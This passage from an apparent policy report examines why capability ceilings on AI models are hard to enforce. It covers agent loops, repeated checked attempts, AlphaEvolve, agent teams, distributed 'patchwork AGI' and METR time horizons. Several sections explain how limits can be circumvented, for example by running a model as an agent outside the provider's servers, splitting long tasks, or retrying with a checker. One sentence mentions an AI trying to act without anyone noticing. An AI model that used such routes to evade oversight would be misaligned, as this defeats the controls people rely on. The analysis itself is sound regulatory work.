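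The definitions of generality and intelligence overlap. A general system counts as strong in intelligence only if it reaches expert level across a broad range of tasks, so a general model that was superb at chemistry and average at everything else might count as weak. Aguirre expects developers under a compute limit to build something like this, using half the computation for general ability and half for a few specialised skills. The liability rules instead define a system as "weak" if it is below expert level at the tasks its developer intends it for, so a mediocre customer-service model that happened to be expert at hacking could count as weak.

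The tiers therefore reduce the problem of uneven ability but don't remove it. A regulator has to combine dozens of skills into three verdicts rather than one, and each verdict needs its own boundary between weak and strong.

### Adding a loop around a tool

A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent without changing the model's parameters. The program sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, such as searching the web or running code. The model replies with the action it would take next. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task is finished.

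Aguirre acknowledges that such wrappers can make language models into agents, and his definition of autonomy includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. To qualify as passive under the liability rules, a system must have little ability to act "even under modest modification". GPT-4 could pass this test because loops didn't make it dependable on long tasks, but a stronger model can fail it with the same loop.

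For general models at expert level, then, the passive category is almost empty. A model placed in RT-2 for its generality and intelligence would move to RT-3 as soon as someone could easily write a loop to run it as an agent, which takes very little work for current models. A company could refuse to run agents on its own servers, but a customer could run the loop elsewhere and send each step as a separate question. The company could detect some of this by monitoring customers' behavior, but passivity would then depend on its supervision of the service rather than on the model itself. If the company released the parameters, it would lose even that control. Aguirre argues that regulators should assume users will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model.

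Aguirre's preferred alternative is to build large systems from smaller parts. Keep the Future Human describes composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI, people can follow what passes between the components, and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Such a system might well be easier to supervise than one large network. But each component would fall in a low tier if tested alone, so the tiers have to apply to the assembled system, including systems that customers assemble themselves. In the paper's third version, he conceded that enough networks, correctly connected, might produce superhuman general AI within the compute limits, and that a badly designed combination could have all the risks of a single giant network.

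### Many human-level copies working together

Karnofsky's point about the power of numbers still applies if every copy runs at human speed. In Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, a group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years. Fifty million copies, each as productive as one expert, could do that much work in about two days if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

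Most work doesn't divide perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others. Let s be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, n the number of copies, and v the speed of each copy compared with a person. Ignoring the cost of communication, the group finishes faster than one person by a factor of

v / (s + (1 − s)/n)

The table compares two ways to use the same number of FLOP per second.

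| Share of work in sequence | 50 million copies at human speed | 5 million copies at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million times faster | 50 million times faster |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |

If even 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, the smaller and faster group finishes ten times sooner. A limit on total FLOP per second treats the two groups as equal, so a developer in a hurry would choose fewer, faster copies as far as the hardware allowed. A limit on each copy's speed would prevent this, but it would do nothing about work that can be split among many copies, such as searching millions of lines of code for security flaws.

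*Superintelligence 5* gives reasons to expect less from adding workers than from making them faster. Someone working ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations also tend to react more slowly than the people in them. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter claimed that significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew about as much, leaving the total almost unchanged. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The commenter blamed scientists' inability to absorb or even notice most of what others produce. AI copies that read a page in two seconds might find it easier to keep up with each other's work, although they would also produce far more to read.

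The OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much a group can do well below the speed limit. It used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 100 agent-years of work. If each agent had generated ten tokens a second with 10^11 active parameters, the group would have used 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which is twice the limit in Aguirre's third version and one five-thousandth of the limit in the fourth. The actual figure could be higher, because OpenAI's model may be much larger than the one in the example above and its agents may have run faster.

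## AlphaEvolve and agent teams: systems stronger than their models

A system can be much stronger than the model inside it without using thousands of copies. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which puts two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, inside a software loop that writes, tests and improves programs. The loop doesn't change the models' parameters, so a limit on training would restrict AlphaEvolve no more than a chatbot built on the same models.

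### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that runs without human help once a person has set it up.

1. The person writes a scoring program, which takes a candidate solution and returns one or more numbers, and supplies a first attempt, which can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other past programs and their scores.
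3. The models propose changes. Flash produces many ideas quickly, and Pro produces fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring program runs each new version, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score. The database favours high scores but also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer on about 75% and beating it on about 20%. Within Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google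 DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update one year later, also reports quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error.

To find out how much the loop contributed, Novikov and colleagues ran the same models without it on two of the tasks, giving them the original program every time instead of the best programs found so far. With the same compute budget, the full loop did significantly better on both. Using only a small model also made the results worse, so the system still depends on the ability of its models.

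Much simpler software can achieve a lot of this. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested three methods, with a budget of $20 each, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second sampled many separate programs from a model and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The third prompted the model with a random selection of its earlier working programs, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four. On one problem, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions and the simple methods fitted only 438, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

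People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. AlphaEvolve had improved the record on a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. A ceiling therefore can't rely on systems like AlphaEvolve being hard to build. Experts who can state a problem well may be scarcer than such systems, and no test of a model measures what those experts contribute.

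### Repeated attempts with a checker

AlphaEvolve works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, 60 attempts give 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If any attempt succeeds, a perfect checker will identify it. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000.

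Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43%. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6%, compared with 26.7% for one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a quarter of the cost.

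A model solves some problems often and others almost never, so its failures are correlated. If every fault had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model solves 27% of a set of 128 mathematics problems per attempt. If the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solves 61% because it almost never solves 44 of them. Different models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model.

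Extra attempts help little without a good checker. When Brown and colleagues gave the same Llama model 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem, it solved 98.4% of the problems at least once. But the system still had to choose which answer to submit. Choosing by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score answers, raised the success rate only from 40.5% with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000. Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges.

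Iyengar also derives a formula for imperfect checkers. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, and s the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, correct or not. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of success after n attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n), which cannot exceed a/s. The table applies this formula to a model whose attempts are correct 5% of the time, with a checker that accepts every correct answer.

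| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with 60 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 82% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |

Repeated attempts therefore add more to some dangerous capabilities than to others. A hacking attempt can be checked automatically by running it on a test copy of the system to see whether it gets in. Much of AI research can also be checked automatically, as AlphaEvolve showed by speeding up Gemini's training. Checking each attempt to make a pathogen requires laboratory work, and Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments. A ceiling based on single attempts would be much looser for hacking and AI research than for laboratory biology, even if it used the same number for all three.

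### Gains from scaffolding

A finished model can be improved by methods such as repeated attempts, tools, better prompts and scaffolding. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed these methods and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each one. Most matched more than a fivefold increase and some more than a 20-fold increase, similar to the range Heim and Koessler gave for post-training. On tasks that suit the method, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

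The survey ran no experiments of its own, and the models it covers are now old. Later studies mostly report test scores instead of compute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with a basic setup and 62.2% with a strong one on SWE-bench Verified, another test of fixing software faults. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% with standard scaffolding and 55.4% with Anthropic's own on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

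These gains can be converted very roughly to Davidson and colleagues' scale. Mertens and colleagues' figure is a 2.2-fold rise in the odds of a correct answer for ten times the training compute. If that also held for coding, the older model's gain would be equivalent to using about 34 times the training compute, and the newer model's to using about three times.

Some evidence suggests that scaffolding matters less for newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and 77.6% with two public scaffolds and 80.9% with its developer's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold mainly changed the cost. Kimi K3, for example, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. But GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a new model can still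 gain a great deal from a better scaffold when the basic one lacks something important.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a different scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. If one of the newly solved tasks is dangerous, a regulator who watches only the overall score will miss it.

### When teams of agents help

A team gives different parts of a job to different agents, which may all run the same model. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a team led by an agent running Claude Opus 4. The lead agent plans an investigation and sends several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search at the same time. On Anthropic's internal research test, this team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. Its advantage was largest on questions that split into many separate searches, such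 as finding the board members of a long list of companies.

Much of that advantage may have come from using more tokens. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computation. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and matched compute budgets. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, team and test.

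| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

In financial analysis, agents could look into regulation, company filings and news separately, then combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, then used much of its budget on messages about information already available. On software faults, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent, although that test used only 20 tasks.

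Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A ceiling on model capability would leave more tasks in the range where teams help, so it might widen the gap between a model and the best system built from it. The exact threshold may not hold elsewhere, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results.

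The newest studies are mostly unfavourable to teams. *PACE* (2026) pooled 358 comparisons between teams and a single agent making one attempt, and the teams scored about 3 percentage points lower on average. In 360 comparisons with one model sampled several times, teams were about 5 points behind and won only 24% of the time. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect losses, which is that a summary one agent passes to another can't contain more information than the original and usually contains less. But it also cites a proof that a team's relative advantage grows as tasks get longer and wider.

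Most of these experiments test whether a team is the best use of a fixed budget. That matters to a customer, but a regulator needs to know the most a system can do on any budget someone might pay for. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, a table by R&D World (2026) based on Anthropic's figures shows Claude Mythos 5 scoring 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. A ceiling between the two single-agent scores would have permitted Opus 4.8 and banned Mythos 5, even though a team of Opus 4.8 agents slightly outscored Mythos 5 working alone.

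Developers are also building larger teams of agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 can divide a task among up to 300 sub-agents, up from 100 in the previous version. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team with only messaging tools organised itself to write proofs in Lean, with about a dozen agents becoming managers of the others. Adding agents doesn't always make a team more efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and that larger teams used more and more tokens on coordination.

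### General ability in a network

So far, a single developer or customer has designed each system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear in a network of agents that nobody designed as a whole, which it calls "patchwork AGI". The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task people can routinely do.

The argument is that agents have different strengths and weaknesses, partly because their builders give them different tools and scaffolds. Specialised agents are often cheaper than the best general model, so companies have a reason to use many of them. Shared communication standards let agents find each other and pass on work. Once delegation is cheap enough, a job that needs several skills can go to several agents, and the network as a whole may have no serious gaps.

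A small example shows what this would do to the scoring rules for uneven ability. Suppose the limit is again 1.0, the level of an expert, and three agents have these scores:

| | Coding | Planning | Persuasion | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Agent C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Network that sends each task to the best agent | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.33 |

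Each agent complies with a limit on the lowest score or on the average score, but the network exceeds both limits. Only a limit on the highest score would have ruled out the individual agents, and that limit would also ban pocket calculators, which do arithmetic better than people.

The table leaves out the overhead of passing work between agents, which the experiments of Kim and colleagues show can be large. The argument is also weakened by the fact that many agents run on the same few models. If Agents A, B and C are all the same model with different tools, they probably share its blind spots, and delegation can't supply a skill that none of them has. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that needs one agent to search, another to read company filings, a third to run calculations and a fourth to coordinate. A leading model of late 2026 could do all four jobs. The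 argument is stronger for a world with a ceiling, where general models would have to stay limited and specialists might be legal.

Recognising such a network would also be difficult, because there is no single system to test and there may be no clear moment when it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking. They would also track which agents keep working together, since a stable, busy cluster could be acting as one system. The network might emerge slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces software that is better at assigning tasks. They would still count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

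### What the ceiling applies to

A ceiling on the model is the easiest to administer, because a model is easy to identify and has a known developer. But the ceiling would have to be extremely strict to account for repeated attempts. Suppose a regulator wants someone who can afford 1,000 independent attempts at a dangerous, checkable task to have less than a 5% chance of success. The model's success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.005%. Testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success to show this directly with 95% confidence. At $10 an attempt, the average cost in AISI's short cyber tasks, testing a single task would cost about $580,000. The result would apply only to the scaffold the testers used.

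A limit on the assembled system would match the danger more closely than a limit on the model alone. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical hacking agent whose model scores below a danger threshold when tested alone. With web search and the ability to run code, the agent can look for weaknesses and try attacks repeatedly. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a model can use in each call, and that testers examine the model at that maximum. This would help with one call, but a task can involve hundreds. A regulator could test the systems a developer sells, but not every system a customer could build from them, especially if the developer has released the model's parameters.

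A rule for the whole organisation could cover every model, team and repeated attempt it runs, and inspectors could check the organisation's computing records. But "human level" is hard to apply to an organisation, because a company of a thousand people can already do far more than any one person. The fair comparison would be with a similar company that doesn't use AI, and such companies may soon be hard to find. An organisational limit would also miss a network whose agents belong to many different companies, each within its own limit.

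## METR's time horizon: measuring task length and autonomy

Many capability tests consist of short questions, which reveal little about whether a system can finish a long job without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated probability. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the agent takes. METR tests each model inside scaffolding, the software that lets it act as an agent, so the result describes the two working together. The measure compares AI systems with people, and a regulator could use it in a rule such as "no system with a time horizon above eight hours at an 80% success rate".

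### From time-limited experts to timed tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure for METR in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and credited the idea to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In a 2023 essay, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo called a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would beat experts given a minute to think, and a one-month AGI would beat experts given a month to run a project. He also defined a (t, n)-AGI, which beats n experts working together for time t, and suggested thinking of superintelligence as roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

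Ngo's definition specifies how many people an AI is compared with and how long they get, which the term "human level" does not. But a system that falls short of the experts on most tasks could still be far above them on the rest, and nobody has a set of tests that covers most of human thought. METR built a narrower version of the definition that it could test.

1. Researchers collect tasks that a computer can mark. The 2025 study used 170: 66 small steps of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.
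2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.
3. Each AI agent attempts every task about eight times, and the researchers record whether it passes.
4. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))), where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
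5. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

By this method, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together.

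### Revisions and error ranges

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to new testing software and enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
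| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models were the same in both columns, but the revision would have put GPT-5 over a legal limit of three hours at 50%. The doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The ranges widened again as models approached the end of the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

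METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

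An outside reanalysis published the same month supports the trend but casts doubt on the individual figures. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when calculating task length, raised horizons by 28–47%.

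Errors of this size matter less for a ceiling than they seem to, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. The range for Opus 4.6 is a bigger problem, since its two ends are about 13 months apart at that rate.

### How reliability changes the limit

A time horizon is meaningful only for a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent that sometimes finishes a long task may not be dependable on one of moderate length.

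Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time, its success rate decays exponentially with the task's length. The formula is p = 0.5^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

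If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

The evidence for a constant failure rate is suggestive. Ord drew the decay curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, but did no formal test. The decay curve has one adjustable parameter, one fewer than METR's. In the first version of METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, while a constant failure rate predicts 0.32. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites figures from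 that month of about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

Other results fit a constant failure rate less well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone set the chance of failure, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a constant failure rate, success should drop clearly between 2 and 30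 minutes, with an agent that has a one-hour half-life succeeding on 98% of 2-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute tasks.

People's success rates also seem to fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the pattern may come from averaging stronger and weaker workers.

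The choice of curve greatly affects results at high reliability. The table shows what each curve implies for a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon | METR's curve, with the March 2026 ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 47 minutes | 2 hours |
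| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 4 minutes |

The estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of seven, and no measurement can yet show which is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

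A regulator therefore has to choose between a 50% and an 80% success rate, and the choice can determine whether a model complies. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so it would break an eight-hour limit set at 50%. Its 80% horizon was probably between two and four hours, so it would comply if the same limit were set at 80%.

For a given task length, setting the limit at a higher success rate allows more capable systems, even though it sounds stricter. The higher rate may also be the wrong one for judging danger. On Ord's model, a system that completes eight-hour tasks exactly 80% of the time has a half-life of about 25 hours and would finish a 107-hour task 5% of the time. With a reliable check on the results, 60 independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 95%. Given METR's finding on GPT-5, that estimate is too high, because retrying doesn't help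 on tasks where a model always fails. High reliability matters more where a single failure ends the attempt, for example if an AI is trying to act without anyone noticing.

### Eight hours as a ceiling

The first difficulty with such a rule is deciding whose hours to count. METR times people who are new to each task, and compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Work that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take a maintainer between 27 minutes and 1.6 hours. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted, so a ceiling of eight contractor hours is well below a day's work by an experienced employee.

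The second is a shortage of long tasks. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and a system passed 80% of them. Given sampling error alone, its true success rate could be from about 66% to 94%, which on Ord's model means an 80% horizon between 4 and 29 hours. More tasks would narrow the range, but people have to do them first. Three successful attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study. Only about half of the attempts on that study's longer tasks succeeded, so the real total might be nearer 7,000 hours.

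The scaffold and token budget also affect the result. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in METR's old testing software and 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164. Most such differences were within the measurement noise, and on the revised suite the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons in both. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model using a separate set of practice tasks, then checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. This works for research, but a legal limit would have to fix the scaffold and the budget or accept that a better scaffold could push a legal model over the limit. Applying the limit would also mean waiting for results, since METR needs at least one to two weeks per model. In May 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

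The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. They found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The November update added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

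OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how the company's agents perform in its own research, supports the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, and completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The last figure implies a 50% horizon of a few hours on real research, far below the working week reported for METR's suite.

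Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports an even larger gap. Naam estimated METR-style 80% horizons from models' general capability scores and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The estimates are conversions from another index, not METR measurements, and one objection Naam lists is that some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks can't be done, an agent has to pass 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and under Ord's model its 80% horizon falls from a third of its half-life to about an eleventh.

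METR doesn't claim that its measure covers work in general. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job that fills an eight-hour day. A general human-level limit based on METR's task suite would probably stop AI well before it matched people at messy work. The suite would work better for a narrower limit on hacking or automated AI research, where much of the work is software and a computer can often check it.

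People can get around a limit on task length by dividing the work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone can split it up. In its long tasks, each step depends on the last, but a person or a test program can still check the work along the way. An agent that succeeds on a day's work 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of finishing 20 such days in a row. If someone checks each day's work and allows up to three independent tries, the chance rises to 99.2% for each day and about 85% for all 20, even though the agent still complies with an eight-hour limit.

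### Scales of autonomy

A time horizon measures how much an agent can do without help, while other scales describe how much its users let it do. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind, treats these separately. It grades performance against skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. It grades narrow and general systems separately, and a general system is given a level if it reaches that level on most tasks. A limit at "Expert" would share the weakness of Ngo's definition, because a system could be superhuman at a dangerous minority of tasks and still not count as a superhuman general system.

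The paper's second scale, for autonomy, describes the AI's role, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the role left to the user.

| Level | *Levels of AGI*: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts | Operator: directs the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when asked | Collaborator: shares planning and work with the agent |
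| 3 | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Consultant: gives advice when the agent asks |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with guidance from a person | Approver: steps in only for risky or blocked actions |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: watches and can stop the agent |

*Levels of AGI* says that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but that designers may still choose a lower one. Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Changing one setting, without changing the model, can turn a coding agent that needs permission for every command into one that runs all night. Aguirre's tiers, by contrast, count a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so.

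For a ceiling, Aguirre's approach is safer. A cap at level 3 would govern how companies deploy their agents and might prevent many accidents, but anyone who controls the software could remove the cap in minutes. Feng and colleagues also propose testing for the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a set standard of accuracy, which comes closer to measuring ability. Like METR's measure, this test would describe what the agent can do without help, regardless of what its current settings allow.

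### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A different way to escape the limits of one suite is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, puts dozens of benchmarks on a single scale. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. For model m on benchmark b, the index assumes

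expected score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch AI collects all the scores it can find and chooses the values of C, D and α that fit them best. No model needs to have taken every test. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the fit can compare A with C. This lets the index continue after models have mastered its older benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

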